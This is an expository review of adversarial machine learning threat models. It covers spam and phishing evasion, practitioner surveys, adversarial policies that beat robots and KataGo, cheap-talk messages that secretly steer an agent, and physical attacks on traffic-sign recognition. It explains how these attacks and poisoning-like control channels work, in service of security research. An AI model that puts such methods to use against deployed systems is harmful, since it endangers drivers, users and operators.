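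Gilmer and colleagues also ask whether the attacker or the defender has to commit first. If the attacker settles on a method before the defender builds the model, the inputs made with that method follow a pattern, and the defender can collect samples and train on them. If the defender goes first, the attacker can tailor each input to the finished model, leaving no fixed pattern to learn. Some published detectors of adversarial images might have worked against attackers who had already committed to a method. Their designers hadn't made clear which order they assumed, and other researchers broke the detectors by tailoring inputs to them.

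Spam is a repeated game in which spammers and filter designers keep adapting to each other. Gilmer and colleagues praise a filter by D. Sculley and colleagues that handled deliberately misspelled words. A spammer who studied the filter could surely have evaded it, but it addressed a trick that spammers commonly used at the time.

That is hard to reconcile with the advice from Carlini and colleagues, who see no justification for studying attackers unaware of the defence. Whether their advice applies depends largely on how much harm a failure does and how fast the defender can respond. A spam filter that misses a new trick for a week lets through some unwanted mail, and its operator can then update it. The maker of a self-driving car can't wait for a successful attack to learn what to fix, because that attack could kill someone.

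### The older work on spam

Researchers modelled attackers this way well before the work on image classifiers. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) described classification as a game between a classifier and an adversary who changes the data to escape detection. Their method computes the adversary's best response and then builds the classifier that does best against it. In their spam experiments, this classifier greatly outperformed one trained in the standard way.

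Their adversary knew the classifier perfectly, an assumption that Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called unrealistic. Lowd and Meek's attacker instead learns by sending inputs and seeing how the classifier labels them. They also put a price on each change:

*a*(*x*) = Σᵢ *aᵢ* |*xᵢ* − *xᵢᵃ*|

Here *xᵃ* is the message the spammer would ideally send, *x* is the altered message, and *aᵢ* is the cost of changing feature *i* by one unit. Replacing the word "free" has a low cost, whereas removing the link to the shop defeats the purpose of the message. The attacker looks for the lowest-cost message that the filter will accept. Lowd and Meek ask whether an attacker can find such a message, or one whose cost is nearly as low, with a reasonable number of queries.

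This model separates feedback, which the attacker gets from queries, from influence, which the costs describe. The costs also make membership in the influence set a matter of degree, because a change with a very high cost is almost the same as an impossible one.

Gilmer and colleagues also took up a distinction from Marco Barreno and colleagues' 2006 work on classifying attacks. One spammer may want to get any advertisement past the filter, while another may need to deliver one particular message. Both have the same knowledge of the filter and can send mail to the same addresses, but the first can discard a message that fails and write a completely different one.

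Actual spammers often had less information than either model assumed. According to a history of spam by 150sec, an online news outlet, early attacks were largely blind because spammers had no reliable way to tell which messages had arrived.

### What attackers did to a phishing detector

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) present the best-known evidence on real attackers in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognise fraudulent web pages. The detector sends pages it classifies with low confidence to human analysts.

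According to a summary by NIST (2025), researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 uncertain samples. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring images, with no sign of optimisation. Apruzzese and colleagues note that people have known such techniques for decades.

The figure of 100 in 4,600 does not measure how common evasion is. In their slides, the researchers report a larger total, about 9,000 uncertain samples in July 2022 alone, and say that the vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. They then looked closely at a small subset of the rest. This gives good evidence of how some attackers got past the detector, but weak evidence of how many did.

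A phishing page also has to deceive a person. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, showed 126 people screenshots of real pages that had evaded a commercial detector, without telling them the study was about phishing. Some pages fooled most participants, including IT experts, while most users easily recognised others as fakes. Most of the pages the company supplied were poorly made. Blurring a logo may confuse the detector, but it can alert the victim, so this attacker is limited in what the page can show even though they control all of it.

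Apruzzese and colleagues use Facebook's spam detection to illustrate the effort an attack can require. The system has four layers, and the first ones aim to stop attacks that need many attempts. Few events reach the deep learning model at the bottom, and the system doesn't respond immediately, so an attacker may not know what caused a message to fail. Attacking only the bottom model would not get a spammer's message through.

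Apruzzese and colleagues also examined a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. A real attacker might prefer the faster method, yet researchers usually measure an attack's efficiency by the number of queries. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found only three that gave a cost in money and none that counted human effort.

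They therefore see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are more common. This conflicts with the practice of assuming that the attacker has full knowledge, though a defender could reasonably use such a defence to reduce the number of attacks while still expecting a determined attacker to get through.

### Face checks and false identities

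Fraudsters have also attacked face recognition with simple props. ID.me, a company that verifies identities for US government agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. According to NIST, people wore masks or presented deepfakes, photographs or videos of somebody else to claim unemployment benefits during the COVID-19 pandemic. In a later case, prosecutors said a New Jersey man had used wigs to get fake driving licences verified as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

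The 80,000 figure counts attempts, so it doesn't measure how often the checks failed. But it does show that many people attacked a deployed system through its ordinary input, using methods such as wigs and photographs that don't require the model's gradients.

Many other cases that researchers describe as real-world attacks involved no criminals. NIST lists several in which researchers evaded commercial filters for malware or email, and notes that these demonstrations did not lead to attacks in the wild. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews similar cases, mostly from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, and considers who would want to carry out each attack. Some of the attacks would not achieve the attacker's supposed goal. Academics had shown that others worked, but it was unclear who else would want to carry them out.

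### What practitioners report

Surveys of people who build these systems give a broader but less detailed picture. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) questioned 139 practitioners, of whom 17.3% said somebody had circumvented one of their AI systems or workflows. When asked for details, only five described attacks on machine learning itself. Three of the five described evasion. Two of those cases concerned errors in self-driving cars that the participants doubted were intentional. In the third, job applicants sent spam to work out the best strategy.

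Another participant had seen users submit different comments to find out what set off a spam and abuse filter, then share the results to help others avoid it. A group using this feedback to search by hand could learn a lot even if none of its members knew how the model works.

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could access and compared the answers with the assumptions behind common attacks.

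| Access for outsiders | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Can submit inputs and see outputs, but nothing else | 32.8% |
| No access to data, inputs, model or outputs | 25.1% |
| Can submit inputs only | 7.4% |
| Enough access for white-box evasion | 4.1% |

The last row overlaps with categories not shown, and a quarter of participants skipped at least one of the relevant questions. Grosse and colleagues conclude that all six attacks they examined are possible in practice, but that research is often "too generous" to the attacker. For example, eight of the eleven black-box evasion attacks they compared needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Only 4.8% of participants set a limit in that range, while 36.5% allowed no queries and about 15% allowed fewer than 100. But nearly a quarter allowed more than 1,000 or set no limit, so an attack that needs several hundred queries is still relevant.

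The survey is weaker evidence about input-only attackers than the table might suggest. An engineer whose system films a public road could truthfully answer that outsiders can't query the model, even though anyone can put an object in front of the camera. Grosse and colleagues warn that they measured only the channels practitioners knew about, so the real exposure may be greater. They also didn't recruit people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT, so the results are a poor guide to assistants that read web pages.

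### Attackers who may go unnoticed

The most serious objection is that skilled attackers may leave no evidence. The phishing study is especially open to this objection because of how such detectors sort pages. The system that Draganovic and colleagues describe scores each page on its resemblance to known brands. It classifies high-scoring pages as phishing, sends middling ones to analysts, and classifies low-scoring ones as benign. An attacker who optimised a page successfully would push its score from high to low, so the page would never enter the analysts' queue, where researchers might have found it.

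Practitioners may miss attacks as well. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) states that attacks on machine learning systems are much more frequent than many practitioners realise, and that their security awareness is generally low. In the 2022 survey, almost a third of the descriptions of circumventions were too vague to classify.

Apruzzese and colleagues accept the point. In their poster, they call the absence of gradient-based attacks a *probatio diabolica*, a legal term for something practically impossible to prove, and add that real attackers may compute gradients. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) both repeat that nobody has identified a real attacker using gradients, but they cite work led by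 Apruzzese for this, so they add little independent evidence.

The evidence strongly supports the claim that simple attacks are common and often work, so a defender who ignores them in favour of optimised noise has the wrong priorities. But it would be wrong to assume that no attacker optimises, particularly where a single success is worth a lot of money.

### Cheaper tools

Even if few attackers optimise today, optimised attacks could become cheaper. Konstantin Berlin, then head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that the expensive part of an attack was building a tool that could produce varied attacks with no obvious feature in common, rather than the optimisation itself. Building such a tool is software engineering, which AI coding tools have made much cheaper, so a threat model based on attackers' costs in 2022 needs regular revision.

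Attackers can also search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one each time. *Adversarial attacks on phishing webpage detectors via heuristic search techniques*, by Lo Re, Morana and Rizzo, uses automated search to alter the phishing pages themselves instead of the numbers a detector extracts from them. Both examples come from researchers. Choosing the best result still requires feedback from the target or a stand-in for it.

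There is some evidence of automation among criminals. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) reports semi-automated fraud against machine learning systems, based on interviews. Push Security, which sells phishing protection, reports that attackers commonly give fake Microsoft login pages a completely different underlying structure from the real page. These pages come from phishing kits, which are packaged tools for running such attacks. People have also planted instructions for AI systems on public web pages. None of this shows criminals optimising against a particular model, and public evidence of that remains very thin as of 2026.

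Some researchers would prepare for such attackers anyway, because a defence takes years to develop and attackers can change tactics in days. Gilmer and colleagues agree that research should consider future threats, but want it to favour situations with some basis in real systems. Goodfellow adds that small changes to images were meant as a toy problem, and that he and his colleagues had hoped its solutions would carry over to harder problems. By 2018 the best solutions did not seem to carry over, which weakens the case for treating that work as preparation for future attacks.

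Better tools mainly help an attacker search the influence set. A scammer with an automated search can test thousands of versions of a fake login page, but still has to publish a page that a victim will believe.

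## Attacks made by behaving in a shared environment

A pedestrian near a delivery robot, or a driver next to an automated car, can influence the system only by moving where it will observe them. Most research on such attackers uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards for the results, and adjusts itself to earn more. The resulting agent follows a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action for each observation.

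### From edited observations to ordinary actions

Early attacks on these agents edited their observations directly. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play four Atari video games from images of the screen, then applied the fast gradient sign method to each image before it reached the policy. With white-box access, they often cut an agent's score by half or more by changing each pixel by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another version changed only a few pixels, but by larger amounts. In Pong, it drew a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball. The attacks also worked, though less well, when Huang and colleagues computed the changes on a surrogate model, an agent they had trained separately on the same game.

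This attacker has to compromise the system to alter the image between the screen and the policy. Someone who could alter only what the screen shows would have little hope of producing a change of 0.001, because a change that small is lost when a computer stores the image in the usual 8-bit format, which has only 256 levels of brightness. Huang and colleagues suggested that paint on a road might confuse a self-driving car in a similar way, but they did not test this.

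Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, studied an attacker who can't directly edit another agent's observations. They point out that pedestrians and other drivers affect what a car's camera records, but only in physically realistic ways, and can't make a building disappear. Similarly, a trader can place orders that appear in a rival's market data, but can't change anyone else's orders. They asked whether such an attacker could still make another agent fail just by choosing how to behave in their shared environment. An adversarial policy is a way of behaving chosen for this purpose.

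### How a fixed target simplifies the attacker's problem

Gleave and colleagues model the situation as a two-player Markov game. Let *s* be the state of the environment, *u* the attacker's action and *a* the target's action. At each step both players act, and the environment moves to a new state *s′* with probability *T*(*s′* | *s*, *u*, *a*). Each player then receives a reward that depends on both states and both actions. The games in their experiments are zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss.

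Such games are hard to solve in general, because each player's best policy depends on what the other does. But a deployed agent usually has a fixed policy, π. Developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining can't introduce new faults. For the attacker, a frozen target is just another part of the environment:

*T′*(*s′* | *s*, *u*) = Σₐ π(*a* | *s*) · *T*(*s′* | *s*, *u*, *a*)

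The sum averages over everything the target might do, so the target's action no longer appears on the left-hand side. What remains is a Markov decision process, a problem with a single player. The attacker looks for the policy that maximises the expected value of

Σₜ *γᵗ* · *R*(*sₜ*, *uₜ*, *aₜ*, *sₜ₊₁*)

where *R* is the attacker's reward at each step and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

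The attacker can't calculate *T′* without knowing π, even with a perfect understanding of the physics. But it can play against the target many times and learn from the results, using the same kind of algorithm that trained the target. Gleave and colleagues allow the attacker unlimited black-box access to the target's actions but no access to its weights or internal values.

This attacker also has an advantage over someone who tapes a sign, since the tape stays fixed as the car approaches. An adversarial policy chooses a new *u* at every step and can respond to what the target has just done.

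### Winning by lying on the ground

The experiments targeted simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play, in which an agent practises against earlier versions of its opponent. These robots had trained for 680 to 1,360 million steps. Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. It received a reward only for winning.

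In a game called You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of the time, while an adversarial blocker won 86% of the time without ever standing up. The adversarial blocker fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched, even though it could have gone past.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the opponent's position from the runner. They replaced that part of its observation with a fixed value typical of the start of a game and left everything else unchanged.

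| Runner | Wins for a normal blocker | Wins for the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Observes the blocker's position | 47% | 86% |
| Receives a fixed value instead | 78% | About 1% |

The blinded runner did worse against the normal blocker but beat the adversary 99% of the time. The adversary's policy and the physics were the same as when the runner could see. The adversary must therefore have been winning through what the runner observed, since physical obstruction would have worked on a blinded runner too. The runner did worse against the adversary when it had more information, whereas an ideal reasoner never does, because it can ignore whatever doesn't help.

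Unusual behavior alone doesn't explain the adversary's success in You Shall Not Pass, where opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time. Such opponents won 30% to 50% of the time in a penalty shootout, so some of the adversary's success there may have come from the target's general weakness against unusual opponents.

The attack worked less well when the rules restricted the attacker's movements. In a sumo game between humanoids, a player who falls over loses, so the adversary could not win by lying down. It learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead, and in 88% of games against one target, the target fell over trying to tackle it. Against two other targets it won 62% and 45% of the time, less often than the best normal opponents did. It did worse still in sumo between four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the adversary controlling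 fewer joint positions, 15 compared with 24. That is plausible, but four-legged robots may also be harder to topple.

### Why fine-tuning did not end the problem

One defence is to fine-tune the target, here the runner, by training it further on games against the adversary. This cut the adversary's win rate to around 10%, but the runner could no longer play well against a normal blocker. Fine-tuning against both opponents mostly prevented this, although the normal blocker then won 57% of the time, up from a little under half before any fine-tuning.

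Gleave and colleagues then froze the fine-tuned runners and repeated the attack. The new adversaries won at least as often as the original had. Freezing the fine-tuned runner gives the attacker a new single-player problem, and the runner has practised only against the original adversary, which solved the old problem.

The new adversaries won differently, by lying on the ground and tripping the runner. Fine-tuning may therefore have protected the runner against being confused, leaving only attacks that involve physical contact, which are no longer input-only. Gleave and colleagues took this as a sign that training against many adversaries might work, but later experiments on a much stronger target are less encouraging.

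### Attacks on the Go program KataGo

The simulated robots were clumsy, so they may have failed because they lacked skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this explanation by attacking KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, capture stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board than their opponent. KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search that looks ahead. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

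In a game of Go against KataGo, the attacker can only place stones or pass, like any other player. While training their adversary, though, Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's network on any position. They call this grey-box access because it gives them more than KataGo's moves but not its weights or gradients. The adversary used the network to predict KataGo's replies when planning its own moves.

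The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. KataGo, playing without search, passed too early and lost 99.9% of games. The attack depended on scoring rules written for computer Go, under which KataGo got no points for areas that still contained the adversary's stray stones. Wang and colleagues wrote a patch that stopped KataGo from passing too soon, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

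They then repeated the attack on the patched program and found a more serious weakness. The new adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. With 4,096 visits per move, a setting that Wang and colleagues estimate is much stronger than the best human players, the unpatched KataGo lost 97.3% of games. With ten million visits, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

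The adversary loses to amateur Go players, but it beats KataGo because its training taught it about that particular opponent. This training used about 14% of the computing power that went into KataGo.

Unlike a system that relies on a camera, KataGo receives a complete and accurate record of the board, even during an attack. The network makes its mistake when it evaluates the position, so better sensors or checks on the source of the data would not help.

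### From a trained adversary to human players

People had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either weakness before them. They needed an automated search to find the ring attack, but a person can use it without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the method by studying the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat any opponent.

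For comparison, in July 2026 the leading professional Shin Jin-seo became the first player to beat KataGo in an official game, and he had a two-stone advantage (천, 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*). He played a newer version than Pelrine did, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the gap between them still gives some idea of how much an attacker can gain by exploiting a specific weakness.

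Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both of which are superhuman. Human players using the same idea did far better, and have beaten both programs as well as FineArt and Sai. A person can adapt the method to a new opponent, whereas the adversary still chose its moves as if it were playing KataGo.

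### Attempts to defend KataGo

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new version, and it began winning again.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two of their own. In the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. In the second, they trained a new program using a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and Wu had suggested that this might explain why it misjudges large rings.

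The table shows how often a newly trained ring-attack adversary beat each version. The 27% figure comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

| Version of the target | Visits per move | Wins for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more of the same training | 4,096 | 65% |
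| | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with positions from newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The figures depend on both the defence and how long the researchers trained each adversary, so a higher number doesn't prove that a version is weaker. They do show that none of the defences withstood attack. The vision transformer result makes it unlikely that convolutional networks are the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only practises against itself may never come across the positions it misjudges.

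In the nine-round experiment, KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary more than 95% of the time and kept beating the earlier ones. But small changes to the shape of the ring, or to the stones inside it, were enough to defeat it again. People find these variations about equally easy to handle. KataGo seems to have learned individual examples instead of the general idea, even after training on many of them.

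The defences did increase the computing power attacks needed. One new adversary used less than 5% of the computing power spent on the nine-round version. It beat that version in 81% of games at 512 visits, but in only 4% at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. This trick beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 visits but worked less well with more search. Operators who can run more search therefore get some protection, though so far only against some of the attacks.

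An attacker playing Go has few legal moves at each turn, but a game lasts for hundreds of moves, so the number of strategies is enormous. Tseng and colleagues had expected Go to be one of the easier places to build a robust system, because the attacker's moves are so limited at each turn and the program is far stronger than people. When an attacker acts repeatedly, the influence set contains every way of responding to the target over the whole encounter, so it is much larger than the set of options at any single moment.

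They propose, but did not test, a defence in which the target changes while an attacker is still learning to exploit it. The attacker would then no longer face a fixed opponent, so the attack could not be reduced to a single-player problem. The drawback is that the developer can't validate the system once and rely on the result.

### Attackers with no part in the task

An opponent in Go or football is part of the game, so its actions change the target's real situation as well as its observations. Lim and Soh (2022), in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied an adversary that affects only the target's observations. In their simulation, a robot has to load two boxes onto a cart while a person stands on the other side of a road that neither can cross, so the person can affect the robot only by being seen. The robot knows the exact position of everything that matters.

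Lim and Soh trained five robots alongside a person who moved at random, and all five learned the task almost perfectly. Adversaries that controlled the person then made the robots fail. In some cases the robot's score fell below zero, because each step carries a small penalty. In a typical failure, the person loitered near a corner of the map, and the robot froze on its way to the second box and stayed there. Some adversaries also worked on robots they had never trained against, occasionally better than the adversary trained for that robot.

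The person's position was irrelevant, but the robots hadn't learned to ignore it. During training the random walker had stayed within a small area, so a person in the corner was new to them. When Lim and Soh retrained the robots with a person who wandered more widely, the adversaries had almost no effect, and average scores stayed between 5.27 and 5.60 out of 6.

This defence is the most successful in these studies and takes few resources, but it may not extend far. Two numbers describe a person's position on a small map, so a walker can cover most of the possibilities. That isn't feasible for a humanoid's joints or a game of Go. Lim and Soh also don't specify whether they trained new adversaries against the retrained robots, which matters because the fine-tuned runners in the earlier experiments also looked safe until somebody repeated the attack.

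*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who controls neutral agents in the target's environment. These agents take no side in the target's task, like extra cars on a road. The attacker might want one manufacturer's cars to crash to benefit a competitor. The attacker doesn't know the target's reward or the full state of the environment, and learns only how each episode turned out. A second neural network uses the neutral agents' own partial observations to estimate how much each step contributed to that outcome, and the attacker trains on these estimates.

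On four maps of the strategy game StarCraft II, the neutral agents reduced the targets' win rates from 95–100% to 10% or less. In a driving simulator, the target's success rate fell from 100% to 12% on a motorway and from 72% to 28% at an intersection. But neutral cars can also block the target, and the training method rewards delaying or damaging it, so the figures don't separate the harm caused by confusion from the harm caused by obstruction, which would hinder a human driver too.

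### Messages that have no effect on the task

In *Adversarial Cheap Talk*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2023) reduced the attacker's influence even further. In game theory, cheap talk means messages that don't directly change anyone's payoff, including the sender's. The attacker can only append a few numbers to the target's observation. Lu and colleagues compare this to renting an interactive billboard beside a road, tagging content that a recommender system will process, or placing market orders too far from the current price to be filled.

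Formally, a Cheap Talk MDP is an ordinary Markov decision process with an extra channel. In state *s* the attacker sends the message *m* = *f*(*s*), and the target observes both *s* and *m*. The message affects neither what happens next nor the reward:

*P*(*s′* | *s*, *m*, *a*) = *P*(*s′* | *s*, *m′*, *a*) and *R*(*s*, *m*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *m′*, *a*) for all messages *m* and *m′*

The function *f* is deterministic and stays the same throughout a training run. The attacker can't hide any part of the true state, see the target's actions or read its parameters. But the target is still learning while it receives the messages, whereas the robots and KataGo had finished training before anyone attacked them.

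Lu and colleagues prove that such an attacker has no influence on a tabular learner, which keeps a separate table entry for every combination of state and message. Suppose two copies of the learner train in the same environment, one receiving messages from *f* and the other from a different function *g*. The message depends only on the state, so the first copy uses only the entries (*s*, *f*(*s*)) and the second only the entries (*s*, *g*(*s*)). These entries match at the start because the learner initially treats all messages alike, so both copies have the same chance of taking each action. Since messages change neither the next state nor the reward, both copies also have the same chance of every experience, and the same experience leads to the same update. The entries therefore still match after each update, and the two copies remain equally likely to take each action throughout training.

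The proof relies on the attacker using the same function throughout. If the attacker switched functions after training, a tabular learner could reach table entries it had never updated and behave as if untrained.

A neural network uses the same parameters for every combination of state and message, so learning from one situation also changes its behaviour in others, and the attacker can choose messages that make these side effects harmful. Lu and colleagues saw signs of this in Cartpole, a standard task where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. With hostile messages, what the agent learned from the early part of an attempt interfered with what it learned from the end. When they trained the sender to help instead, lessons from the two parts reinforced each other and the agent learned faster. The hostile messages greatly reduced the rewards agents earned during training in Cartpole and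 other simple environments.

The attacker can also gain control of the agent after training. In an exercise called Reacher, the agent learns to move a robot arm to a blue circle. During training, the attacker sends messages that teach the agent a hidden link between certain numbers and certain movements. After training, the attacker sends new messages that use this link to steer the arm to a yellow circle of the attacker's choosing. The steered agents did almost as well at the attacker's task as an agent trained directly on it.

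This control goes well beyond the earlier attacks, which could make an agent fail but couldn't direct it. However, when Lu and colleagues trained Reacher agents with random messages and then let an attacker practise against the finished agent, the attacker could not steer the arm as well. The strongest result here therefore comes partly from influence over training, which makes the attack close to data poisoning.

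### The access each attack needed in preparation

In all of these studies the attacker has little influence over the deployed system but a great deal of staging access.

| Attack | Access used in preparation | Influence on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Gleave and colleagues | 20 million steps with the actual target, observing its actions | Movements of one simulated body |
| Wang and colleagues | Free use of KataGo's network on any position | Legal moves in Go |
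| Lim and Soh | 800,000 steps with the target or a similar robot | Position across the road |
| Peng and colleagues | Repeated episodes with the target, about 2 million on one map | Movements of neutral agents |
| Lu and colleagues | 8,388,608 simulated targets, each trained from scratch, for Cartpole | A few added numbers, during and after training |

Gleave and colleagues let the attacker sample the target's actions but explicitly rule out access to its weights, and Wang and colleagues also rule out direct access to the weights. Lu and colleagues nevertheless describe both teams' attacks as assuming "access to a pre-trained victim's parameters", and present their own attacker as much more restricted. Their description may reflect the fact that hardly anyone could play millions of steps against a target without having a copy of it. Gleave and colleagues did run their targets from published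 weights, although the attack used only the actions.

Lu and colleagues' attacker faces restrictions only while the real target is training and operating. Beforehand, the researchers simulated the target's environment and learning algorithm, trained thousands of agents at a time, and used every agent's score to improve the messages. This took two hours on four graphics processors for Cartpole. The attacker never needs to see the agent it will control, but it needs a good simulation of how someone else will train that agent. Gleave's attacker needs no knowledge of the training but must practise against the finished agent or a copy. Each attacker needs something the other doesn't, so it makes little sense to call one weaker.

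Newer methods can require more preparation than their threat models suggest. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian et al., 2025) uses a language model to write and refine the rewards that train the adversary, and reports higher success rates than earlier methods. The attacker has no access to the target's parameters and can't change its actions. But the method also looks for the moments when a mistake would harm the target most, which it defines by replacing some of the target's actions with random ones and measuring how much worse the target does. An attacker could do this to a copy in a simulator, but not to somebody else's robot. The attacker also sees the target's observations, which a bystander normally wouldn't.

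A threat model should also count staging access held by people other than the attacker. Pelrine needed only the records of games the trained adversary had already played. Once one group has done the computationally intensive search and published the result, an attacker with no computing power and no copy of the target may be able to use it.

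## Attacks through objects and signals in front of sensors

A printed pattern is easy to share, since anyone with the file and a printer can use it. But the attacker controls only the printed object. The printer changes the colours slightly, and distance, angle and lighting affect how the object looks to the camera. Software may also resize and compress the picture before the model receives it. Any of these steps can remove the detail that makes the attack work.

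In the notation used earlier, the attacker needs a single *u* that still works when the sensing function *h* combines it with any of many possible world states *w*.

### Expectation over transformation

The standard way to find such a *u* comes from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. Other researchers had found that adversarial images often stopped working after a small change of angle or lighting, which suggested that real systems might not be at risk. Athalye and colleagues included these changes in the search for the attack. They called the method expectation over transformation. With *W* as a probability distribution over viewing conditions, the attacker looks for

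*u\** = argmax over *u* in *U* of E [ log *P*(*y\** | *h*(*w*, *u*)) − *λ* · *d*(*h*(*w*, *u*), *h*(*w*, *u*₀)) ], with *w* drawn from *W*

Here *y\** is the label the attacker wants, and *P* is the probability the model gives it. *u*₀ is the unaltered object, *d* measures how different the altered and unaltered objects look to the camera, and *λ* sets the weight the attacker gives that difference. The attacker picks the change that works best on average over many viewing conditions, with a penalty for looking different from the original.

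A computer can't check every condition, so it draws a random batch of conditions, calculates how to shift each colour to do better on that batch, and repeats with a new one. This requires the model's gradient, and therefore white-box access to a model, as well as a simulation of *h* that includes errors in the printer's colours.

Athalye and colleagues used the method to design surface patterns for a 3D-printed turtle and baseball. They photographed each 100 times from a wide range of viewpoints. The classifier had recognised the unaltered prints every time.

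| Printed object | Label the attacker wanted | Classified as that label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | Rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | Espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

In simulations with 200 pairs of object and target label, the average success rate was 83.4%, but some pairs did much worse.

An attack that has to work under more conditions generally needs a more visible change. The attacker also has to guess *W*, and a bad guess can make the attack fail. An attacker who knows which road a sign is on and which direction cars approach from can plan for fewer conditions than one designing a pattern for any road.

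The turtle fooled a classifier, which only has to label an object in a picture, whereas a car's vision system first has to find the object in a busy scene. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that researchers had already extended expectation over transformation to models that find objects as well as label them.

### Traffic signs and production cars

The first physical attacks were on research models. In 2016, Mahmood Sharif and colleagues printed patterned eyeglass frames that made face recognition models misidentify the wearer. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on a stop sign, and classifiers labeled it a speed-limit sign. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. Its altered signs consistently fooled one car's sign recognition in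 real driving conditions.

Attacks were much less successful in later tests on more cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which appeared at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Ningfei Wang and colleagues tested four production cars against existing academic attacks meant to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph speed-limit sign from the car. The attacks worked in two of the 30 combinations tested. Success against one system is therefore a poor guide to the next. The low total doesn't show that commercial systems are robust in general, because some attacks were completely reliable against a particular function of a particular car.

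One likely reason is that commercial systems commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign therefore has to fool the model in every frame of the approach, because one correct detection defeats the attack. Making the car detect a sign that isn't there may require only a single false detection.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose an attack fools the model in a fraction *q* of frames, and that the *n* frames of an approach are independent. Then

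hiding a sign succeeds with probability *qⁿ*, and

faking a sign succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)*ⁿ*

A hiding attack must work in every frame, while a fake sign may need to be detected in only one. If frames were independent, a hiding attack that works in 90% of frames would succeed over 20 frames only 12% of the time, while a fake sign that works in just 10% of frames would succeed 88% of the time. In practice, each frame looks much like the last, and a system may wait for several detections before it accepts a sign. Both would narrow the gap. Still, reporting the share of frames fooled can make a hiding attack look far more dangerous than it is. Expectation over transformation has the same weakness, because it maximises an average rather than success in every frame.

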